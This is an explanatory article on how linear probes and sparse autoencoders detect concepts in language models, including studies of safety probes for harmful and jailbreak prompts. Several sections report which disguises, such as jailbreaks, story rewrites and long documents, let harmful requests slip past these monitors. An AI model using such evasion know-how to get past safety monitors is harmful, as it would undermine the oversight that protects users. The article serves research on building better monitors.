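# When sparse autoencoder features and linear probes disagree about the same concept

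## Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and how their results are compared

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are both used to find concepts inside a language model, but they can disagree about the same input. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a case in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A linear probe correctly classifies the word "short" as starting with S, and the model can name its first letter, but the autoencoder unit that responds to most words starting with S stays at zero.

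A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal state, using examples that people have labelled for the concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels. It breaks the same internal state into a few active units out of many thousands, and the researcher then looks for a unit that matches the concept. Researchers can use either tool to monitor a model, for instance for harmful requests. On many tasks, though, classifiers built on SAE units do worse than plain probes. The model may not hold the concept in the form the probe suggests, or it could just be that the SAE's units leave something out. Which explanation is right also affects whether researchers should wait for the two methods to agree before saying that a model represents a concept.

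### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. Many studies take activations from the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, each residual stream activation has 2,304 numbers.

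One of those numbers by itself seldom means anything. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a reason: one could apply a random linear transformation to vectors of this kind, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model in which every coordinate had changed. So researchers look for concepts in directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum,

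$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is a fixed direction that belongs to one concept, $f_i$ is how strongly that concept is present in the current input, and $b$ is a constant. If "French" and "question" each had a direction, the activation for a question in French would contain some of both.

Researchers call such a variable a feature, but they define the term differently. Chanin and colleagues use "feature" for what the model itself represents and "latent" for a unit of an SAE, which may or may not capture a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular. Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features under any definition, so researchers cannot check probes or latents against one.

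The linear representation hypothesis holds only in part. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the evidence in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They distinguish a strong version, in which linear features represent all concepts best, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. The weak version has good support, including the success of linear probes on many models. They also list cases that count against the strong version, in which a model uses nonlinear transformations or spreads a feature over several interacting subspaces.

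A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. Superposition is the idea that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

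Superposition causes interference between features. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature that is active at strength 1 also shows up at 0.31 along each neighbour. The network can still work because the features are sparse (two are seldom active together) and because a nonlinearity can filter out small values. In high dimensions, many more features fit with little interference, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Individual neurons do respond to unrelated concepts, but that can happen for reasons other than superposition.

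### What each method optimises

A probe for a yes-or-no concept is usually a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{concept} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $w$ is a vector of weights with one entry for each number in the activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the $w$ and $b$ that give the human labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The vector $w$ is the direction in activation space that best separates the positive examples in this training set from the negative ones.

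What a linear probe learns depends heavily on its negative examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a probe for "is a politician". If the dataset contains only the names of people, some of them politicians, the probe cannot distinguish "politician" from "political" in general. With random tokens as negatives, it cannot distinguish "politician" from "person". When the concept applies to a whole text, the researcher must also combine the activations at many positions into one vector. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests the mean, the maximum, the last token and a weighted sum. The result of comparing two classifiers can also depend on which method is used.

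An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a long list of latent values $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has one row of $W_{enc}$, which determines when it fires, and one column of $W_{dec}$, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly the latent fires. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values, and it pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the $k$ largest values.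 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B commonly have about 16,000 latents, of which perhaps 50 to 100 are active on a given token.

That loss does not refer to any human concept. Researchers hope that the sparse pieces will be the model's features and that people will recognise them, but training does not directly reward either outcome. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested part of this hope by grouping words by which latents they activate. The groups resembled human categories such as "bird", but slightly less closely than groups based on the raw vectors did.

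A linear probe also has a built-in advantage over a single SAE latent. At one token position, thresholding a ReLU SAE's latent is itself a linear classifier, because the latent exceeds the threshold when the encoder row times $x$, plus a constant, does. The latent's weights come from SAE training, which has a different purpose, while the probe is fitted to the labels and can be any linear classifier. The probe can still do worse on new data if it has overfitted its training set. The argument doesn't apply to many latents combined, because a weighted sum of ReLU outputs can produce a bent decision boundary, which a linear probe cannot.

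### Matching a latent to a concept

An SAE comes without names on its latents, so somebody has to decide which one stands for the concept. There are three usual ways.

The simplest way to choose an SAE latent for a concept is to run labelled examples through the SAE and take the latent whose average activation differs most between positives and negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that this method has a weakness, because latents work on different scales. Suppose one latent averages 20 on positives and 17 on negatives, while another averages 1 and 0. The method selects the first, though the second may separate the classes perfectly. A related method trains a classifier on all the latents, with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, and keeps the latents with the largest weights. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares the two methods on concepts that tend to occur together.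 Selecting by weight does better when the researcher keeps only a few latents, but selecting by difference in average activation generally becomes better somewhere between five and ten latents.

The second way starts from a probe. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 26 letters and chose the latent whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity with that probe, meaning the two vectors were closest in direction. For most letters, one or two latents had much higher similarity than the rest, and selecting by classifier weight gave nearly identical results.

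The third way is to have a language model write a description of each latent from texts that activate it, and then to search the descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues score a description by having a language model use it to predict which of a set of new texts will activate the latent. Some of these texts do activate it, and the others are chosen at random. This test often misses a latent that fails to activate when the concept is present, because random texts rarely contain the concept. A good score is also weak evidence that the SAE learned anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of their SAEs at or near random values throughout training, and these SAEs still scored 0.87 on a test of this kind, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

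The first two ways of choosing a latent use labels. An SAE learns its dictionary without them, but "the SAE latent for harmful requests" is usually found by a supervised search through thousands of candidates. In the second way, the researcher picks the latent most similar to the probe, so any similarity then reported between the two is partly a result of the selection. Using automatic descriptions avoids both problems, but someone has to judge which description counts as the concept.

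Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that searching for the best latent for a concept and searching for the best concept for a latent can produce different pairings. For example, the best available latent for "French" might be one that people would describe as "French nouns".

### k-sparse probes and AUROC

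When a single latent matches a concept poorly, one remedy is to allow more than one. The model may represent what people consider one concept as a combination of several. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, suggests that "is the letter L" might really be "is a capital L or a lowercase l". One latent would then miss many of the cases, but two would cover them.

An SAE probe is a classifier trained with labels on latent activations instead of raw ones, and a k-sparse probe is an SAE probe restricted to $k$ selected latents. Gurnee and colleagues introduced k-sparse probing for ordinary neurons, and later work applied it to SAEs. There are too many subsets to try them all (16,384 latents make 134 million pairs), so researchers rank the latents by one of the methods above, keep the top $k$, and train a new logistic regression on those. Setting $k = 1$ tests whether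 a single latent matches the concept, and Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on that case. Tyagi and Heimersheim instead use 1,024 latents to give the SAE probe a strong chance of performing well. The accuracy gap is the difference in performance between a linear probe and an SAE probe on the same task, and its size depends heavily on $k$.

The most common measure of performance is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here are invented scores for six words, from a probe and from a single latent, on the concept "starts with S":

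| Word | Starts with S | Probe score | Latent activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake | yes | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| silver | yes | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| short | yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| zebra | no | 0.65 | 0 |
| table | no | 0.20 | 0 |
| garden | no | 0.10 | 0 |

Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The probe ranks eight correctly and fails only on "short" against "zebra", so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The latent ranks the six pairs that involve "snake" or "silver" correctly and ties on the three that involve "short". Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 7.5/9, or 0.83.

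AUROC needs no threshold, but yes-or-no answers require one, say 0.5 for the probe and anything above zero for the latent. Each then classifies five of the six words correctly. The probe has full recall (it finds every S word) and a precision of 3/4 (one of the four words it flags is wrong). The latent has full precision and a recall of 2/3. Some studies report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a single number. Here it is 0.86 for the probe and 0.80 for the latent. Gurnee and colleagues treat precision and recall as evidence of how broad a concept a unit represents. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit represents something narrower than the concept being tested, while low precision with high recall suggests that it represents something broader or responds to several unrelated things.

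Small differences between scores may be noise. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. On the older of two standard benchmarks, which has five datasets, a difference between two single-run scores at $k = 1$ is reliable only if it is at least about 0.035 in accuracy. On the newer one, which has 113 datasets, 0.004 is enough. Many reported gaps are far larger than either figure. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicts one kind of reconstruction error with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passes the validation tests for it.

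### Four kinds of agreement

A probe and a latent can agree in their directions, their scores over a dataset, their errors on single inputs, or the effects of interventions on the model. Agreement of one kind does not guarantee agreement of another.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the probe's $w$ aligns with either the latent's encoder row or its decoder column. These two vectors can differ, so researchers have to report which one they used. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so 0.1 is a weak resemblance but well outside chance. Two directions with a low cosine can still give identical scores. If the activations in a dataset hardly vary along some direction, adding a large multiple of that direction to $w$ can turn the vector a long way without changing how it ranks any example.

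It makes sense to measure a latent's direction separately from when it fires. Chanin does this on artificial data with known features. One score compares decoder columns with the true directions, and another measures whether each latent fires when its feature is present.

Most of the literature reports scores over a dataset, typically as two AUROC figures side by side. Similar figures show that two classifiers are about equally good, but not that they respond to the same thing. In the invented table, the probe and the latent are each right on five words out of six, but the probe is wrong about "zebra" and the latent about "short". Two classifiers answering a yes-or-no question disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so if each errs on 5% of inputs, they can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 10% of inputs. Measuring how often they disagree requires comparing their answers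 on each input.

Intervention tests change the model's activations and measure the effect on its behavior. Ablation sets a latent to zero, while steering adds a probe's vector or a decoder column to the activations. Two vectors that classify a concept equally well may have quite different effects in these tests, because the direction that best detects a concept in the model's activations is not necessarily the one that affects its behavior.

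### Decodable is not the same as used

A high AUROC shows that a concept is decodable, meaning that a simple function of the activation can recover it, but does not show that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept, as word frequency is with part of speech.

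An older worry was that a probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that tag each word's part of speech using representations from the language model ELMo. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising it. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe had nearly the same accuracy on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

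The method has critics. The authors of *Probing via Prompting* found their own technique scoring 74.48% on such a control task,

 although their other tests had pointed to it as the most selective one they tried. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) traces the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, namely that random labels cannot be present in the representation, so that any success on them must come from the probe. If the activations identify each word, they already hold most of what a probe needs for the random tags.

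Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to each experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states from different points in a model's written reasoning, where a probe could predict the label from position alone. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the controls, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

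Passing a control task still leaves open whether the model uses the information. The same goes for latents: the model never runs the SAE, so an active latent is also something that an outside tool has read off the activations. To test use, one has to intervene. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes from each activation its component along the probe's direction,

$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

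and lets the model carry on from there. If its performance drops, that is evidence that the removed component mattered, provided the removal did not damage other concepts as well. If nothing changes, Barez and colleagues warn, the model may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

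## Detecting harmful intent in user prompts

By early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs without knowing how well they worked. The team had no list of true features to check latents against, so it chose a practical test of whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. A plain linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, classifiers built on SAE latents did worse, and the team cut back its work on SAEs.

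### The prediction and the data

Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do better on prompts like those in its training set, since training fits it to the labels. They predicted that a classifier restricted to a few sparse autoencoder latents would generalise better out of distribution (OOD), meaning to data that differ systematically from the training data. A dense probe can put weight on every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small group of latents. If so, a classifier restricted to those latents would have to rely on the concepts themselves.

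The experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat-tuned version of Google's open model, where probes worked most reliably. Each prompt was reduced to one vector by taking the maximum of each value over all token positions. Using only the token that closes the user's turn worked about as well.

Each prompt's label depended only on the request, so a harmful prompt counted as harmful even if the model failed to refuse it. The harmful examples came from HarmBench, a collection of requests for testing safety training, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, Smith and colleagues disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks meant to get them past a model's safety training. They also placed some harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. A classifier that reacts to alarming vocabulary would wrongly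 label those tasks harmful.

The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set had 3,850 examples from other sources, including prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The training set used four jailbreaks and two innocent tasks as disguises, while the OOD set used two other jailbreaks and two other tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters. Where the jailbreaks varied in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training set to make the OOD test harder.

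### Results

The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD set. No single latent could fit even the training set. Combining five latents closed most of the gap, and with around 20 the k-sparse probe fitted the training data and did nearly as well on new examples of the same kind. But it was distinctly worse than the dense probe on the OOD set, where the team had predicted the opposite. Selecting latents by difference in average activation or by classifier weight gave similar results.

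The SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because they had not been trained on real chat. They came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that DeepMind trained on activations from pretraining text. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap, and the best single latent came close to the probe in some cases. Training new SAEs on chat alone was no better than fine-tuning. Even adding the prompts from the probing experiment to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

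Another experiment removed the restriction to a few latents. The team trained a dense linear probe on $\hat{x}$, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, and compared it with the probe on the original $x$. These are the losses in AUROC:

| SAE | Training set | In-distribution test | OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

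The loss of 0.048 lowers the score from 0.999 to about 0.951. The probe on raw activations therefore ranks a harmful prompt below a harmless one in roughly one pair in a thousand, while the probe on reconstructions does so in about one pair in twenty. Choosing too few latents or the wrong ones cannot explain this loss, because the probe had access to everything the SAE reconstructed. Without the OOD set, a study that tested only on familiar prompts would have found the reconstructions nearly as good as the original activations.

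Disguised harmful requests may be particularly hard to detect for classifiers built on SAE latents. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested 27 SAEs and found that putting a request in a new context or format shifts latent activations more than small edits to its wording do. But raw activations also shift when the prompt changes, so this could be only part of the reason.

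Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to clean the data, so the comparison did not fully separate the two methods. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, before the final experiments. They presume that the linear probe would otherwise have learned these differences and generalised less well, so the SAE contributed to the probe's 0.999. They also think that simpler methods could have found the same problems.

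### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

After this experiment, the team stopped prioritizing fundamental SAE research and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. If current SAEs could not isolate a concept as important as harmful intent while a linear probe found a useful direction for it, that was evidence against SAEs as a practical tool, whatever the reason. Smith and colleagues left open whether the model had no compact concept of harmful intent or the SAEs had failed to learn it.

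The probing result alone would not have changed the Google DeepMind team's plans. They also considered other groups' poor results with SAEs in unlearning, steering and probing, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which studied 113 classification tasks. They did not want to extrapolate to every out-of-distribution setting, and they still expected SAEs to help with exploring puzzling model behaviour and finding faults in datasets. They also acknowledged that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw in SAEs from one that better training could fix. The team later released a larger collection, with SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models and versions tuned for chat. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on such tools is no longer a priority.

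Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test what the team wanted to know. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and in this case they did not. Marks would have preferred an experiment in which people read descriptions of the latents and choose which latents the classifier may use, because the main advantage of latents over a probe's weights is that people can sometimes interpret them.

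One team member replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a large gap "implies failure to find the right concepts". The researcher also said the team disagreed about how much weight the result deserved. Marks's objection is strongest against the k-sparse results, since those depend on the idea that fewer concepts generalise better. It is weaker against the reconstruction experiment, where the classifier was dense in both conditions and the SAE still reduced its performance by 0.048, whereas a perfect SAE would not have reduced it at all.

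### SAEGuardBench and a score below chance

A later benchmark found much larger gaps. Rahman (2026), in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, a single-author preprint, introduced SAEGuardBench, which compares eight detection methods on six datasets. On all four models, the SAE probe had a lower AUROC than the probe on raw activations:

| Model | Linear probe | SAE probe | Difference |
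|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

According to Rahman, the gap remained with wider SAEs, at other layers and with nonlinear classifiers. Rahman attributes it to the SAE's training objective, which can lead it to drop directions that matter for safety but contribute little to the variance of the activations. Rahman recommends using a raw probe to detect harmful prompts and latents to explain why the probe flagged them. In 98% of harmful examples, at least one of the ten most active latents had a description related to safety. Judging how informative such explanations are would also require the figure for harmless prompts, especially those that merely sound dangerous.

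The score of 0.477 for Llama-3.1-8B is slightly worse than guessing, which is odd because a classifier trained with labels should normally do better. Reversing the classifier's output would raise the score to 0.523. The low score might be due to random variation, an SAE that does not suit the activations it receives, or a pattern the classifier learned in training that is reversed in the test data.

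The model itself is unlikely to be the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with a different SAE. Fomin collected 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts and held out each in turn, training classifiers on the other 17 and testing them on the one held out. The SAE probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.838, which is far better than guessing but below the linear probe's 0.912. The two probes used different layers, but this probably matters little, since a raw probe at the SAE's layer was about as accurate as one at the final layer. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe was more accurate than the linear probe (76.2% against 68.3%), so Rahman's finding does not hold for every model.

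Fomin's results also suggest how a classifier might score below chance. Many datasets in this field are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. For example, a classifier can learn to treat emails as benign because the benign examples included a collection of emails. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights in Fomin's classifier for Llama, 14 depended on particular datasets, meaning that leaving out a single dataset removed at least half of the latent's weight or reversed its sign. A classifier that relies on such a pattern can do worse than guessing when the pattern doesn't hold in the test data.

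This can happen without an SAE. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on raw activations from the last token of a prompt. One of them, for Llama-3.1-70B, was 99.4% accurate on prompts from the same sources as its training data. On prompts from new sources, it flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones (5.4% versus 0.5%). Such a reversal could explain Rahman's 0.477, though nobody has shown that it does. Until someone finds the cause, the difference of 0.391 is weak evidence about how much safety information SAEs lose in general.

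### Linear probes that miss disguised requests

Smith and colleagues' linear probe was almost perfect on disguises that it had not seen in training, but other linear probes have done much worse. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) examined a type of safety probe that takes only the final token's activation, compresses it to 64 numbers and predicts whether the request is unsafe. Doda trained these probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreaks. The last row of the table gives false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

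| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests detected | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Disguised requests detected | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more disguised requests but also flag even more harmless prompts. Giving the probe more capacity did not reliably help either. When Doda increased the 64 numbers to 1,024, detection of disguised requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

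The probes often detected the harmful request earlier in the prompt. Across the three models, they missed 696 disguised prompts, and Doda could locate the original request word for word in 279 of them. In all 279, the same probe gave a high score at the tokens of the request, but the score had dropped by the final token. Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt didn't solve the problem, because it flagged every harmless XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak. Doda had more success with a model of how activations change over the course of a prompt. Trained on the same plain examples, it caught 652 of the 696 missed prompts and flagged between 6% and 15% of the harmless ones.

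The difference from the DeepMind result most likely comes from the training data. Smith and colleagues included four jailbreaks in training, along with harmful text inside innocent tasks, so their probe could learn to ignore both disguises and alarming words. Doda's training data included neither. The position of the probe is a less likely explanation, since Smith and colleagues also got good results from a single token near the end of the prompt. But the models and requests also differed, and no experiment has varied the training data alone.

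Wang and colleagues show that a probe can depend heavily on wording when its training data allow it. They rewrote harmful requests to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Their classifiers were at least 98.6% accurate on the original prompts and the benign ones used alongside them in training, but only 8% to 37% accurate on the rewritten ones, most of which they still flagged as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased two of the rewritten sets in a different style, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%.

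When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every original dataset, including HarmBench and AdvBench, where probes trained on other sources had failed badly. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot recognise harm, because the probe may have learned a different distinction that happened to fit its training examples.

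Better-chosen examples reduce this problem but don't remove it. XSTest pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones that contain the same alarming words, so vocabulary is a poor guide to the label. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest for four base models. The probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on held-out XSTest prompts and by 0.03 to 0.20 on an independent set. On the independent set, they also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they were still responding partly to the appearance of harm.

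Google DeepMind had similar difficulties when it developed probes for its own products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 study, describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attack prompts, 70% of attack prompts with known jailbreaks and 99% of those inside very long documents. In a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, a short harmful request hardly changes the average. These figures also reflect a strict threshold, because the team penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

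Replacing the overall average with the maximum of a moving average cut the misses to 3% of known jailbreaks and 2% of attacks in long documents. But this version flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The team then developed nonlinear probes that score short stretches of text separately. The one it selected for further experiments missed 2% of the known jailbreaks and 3% of the attacks in long documents, and flagged 11% of the harmless conversations. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Google has used these findings to deploy misuse probes in Gemini.

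## A comparison on 113 classification tasks

Google DeepMind's experiment tested a single concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one influence on the team's decision, compares SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks. Its results are also mostly negative. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share two authors and both use Gemma Scope SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues were not surprised that SAE probes lost when labelled data were plentiful. Like the DeepMind team, they hoped that restricting probes to a few latents would help in harder conditions, such as when labels were scarce. Each activation in Gemma-2-9B, the base model they used, has 3,584 numbers, so with only twenty labelled examples, many directions separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, most of them by chance.

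The tasks range from easy to very hard. In some, the classifier must decide whether a place is in Italy, whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a piece of code is in Python. In others, it must decide whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The prompts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the main experiments use only the activation at the last token.

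### Choosing the latents

For each task, the team ranked the latents by difference in average activation, ignoring the sign:

$$d_i = \left| \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{pos}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{neg}} \right|$$

The two terms are the averages for latent $i$ over the positive and the negative training prompts. The team kept the $k$ latents with the highest scores and trained a logistic regression on them, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

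According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, who reuse the method, the original team found that correcting for the latents' different scales helps when $k$ is below 32 but isn't needed above that. This correction might therefore have slightly improved the study's 16-latent probes.

The team first tried all the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20. The number of latents in the dictionary hardly mattered. SAEs with more latents active at once gave better probes, and so did a larger $k$. Tyagi and Heimersheim found something similar when they trained spam detectors. An SAE with 262,000 latents, of which 259 were active on average, did worse than one with 16,000 latents, of which 408 were active. This is some evidence against the idea that a concept corresponds to a few latents, because the probes improved as the restriction to a few latents became weaker.

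For the main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues used the least sparse SAE at each of three sizes (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents), with $k$ set to 16 or 128. They chose these settings using test scores and acknowledge that this leaks a little test information, which should have helped the SAE probes, if anything.

### The baselines and the "quiver of arrows"

The team trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations:

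- logistic regression, the usual linear probe
- logistic regression on the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels an example according to the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

For each of the five kinds of classifier, the researchers tried ten settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. Logistic regression most often did best on the test data.

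Comparing the best of many SAE probes with the best baseline on the test set would reward luck. The team instead imagined a practitioner with a set of methods, a "quiver of arrows", who picks whichever method scores highest on validation data and then uses it on new data. They measured how the practitioner's test score changes when SAE probes join the set:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{baselines} + \text{SAE probes}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{baselines})$$

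Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on the validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.91, so the practitioner switches to the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then scores 0.87 on the test data and the baseline scores 0.89, $\Delta$ is −0.02. If no SAE probe beats the best baseline on the validation data, the practitioner keeps the baseline and $\Delta$ is zero.

### Results under five conditions

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Since $\Delta$ is zero on the other 99 tasks, the drop comes entirely from those 14, where the chosen SAE probes scored lower on the test data, on average, than the baseline probes they replaced. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that including several SAE probes gives them more chances to win on validation data by luck,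 which counts against them in this test. But SAE probes also had a lower average score than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

The gaps on individual tasks were mostly small. These are AUROC scores for some of them, using the last token's activation and 128 latents from an SAE with 16,000:

| Task | Linear probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
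| Text is by ChatGPT, not a person | 0.975 | 0.953 |
| Two sentences mean the same | 0.891 | 0.823 |
| Action is morally acceptable | 0.833 | 0.794 |
| Historical figure is a politician | 0.750 | 0.746 |
| Common-sense claim is true | 0.695 | 0.708 |

Most differences are below 0.05, far less than the gaps of 0.2 to 0.4 that Rahman found for three of four models in jailbreak detection. The difference is reversed on a few tasks, such as the last one in the table.

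The difficult conditions were supposed to bring out the advantage of SAEs. The team varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 to test scarce data, and the share of positives from 5% to 95% to test class imbalance. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average at any setting, even though the practitioner chose an SAE probe on as many as 40 tasks in some settings. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the team broke such ties in favour of the SAE probe.

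To test the effect of label noise, the team randomly flipped up to half of the training labels. This also corrupted the validation data, so they dropped the quiver test and compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. The SAE probe did worse on average.

The team also compared the probes directly on eight tasks with shifted data, where validation examples don't resemble the test examples. In three tasks, they changed the language of the prompts. In another three, they altered the spelling or form of names, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two used existing, more extreme versions of standard language tests. Logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probe overall, as in the DeepMind experiment.

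The team repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, except those with shifted data, using SAEs from another public collection. SAE probes again gave no overall advantage, although their advantage on a few tasks was clearer than on Gemma.

### A latent for "living room" that works in English

One of the worst failures on shifted data was in detecting the phrase "living room". The classifiers learned from English sentences, but the test sentences were in French.

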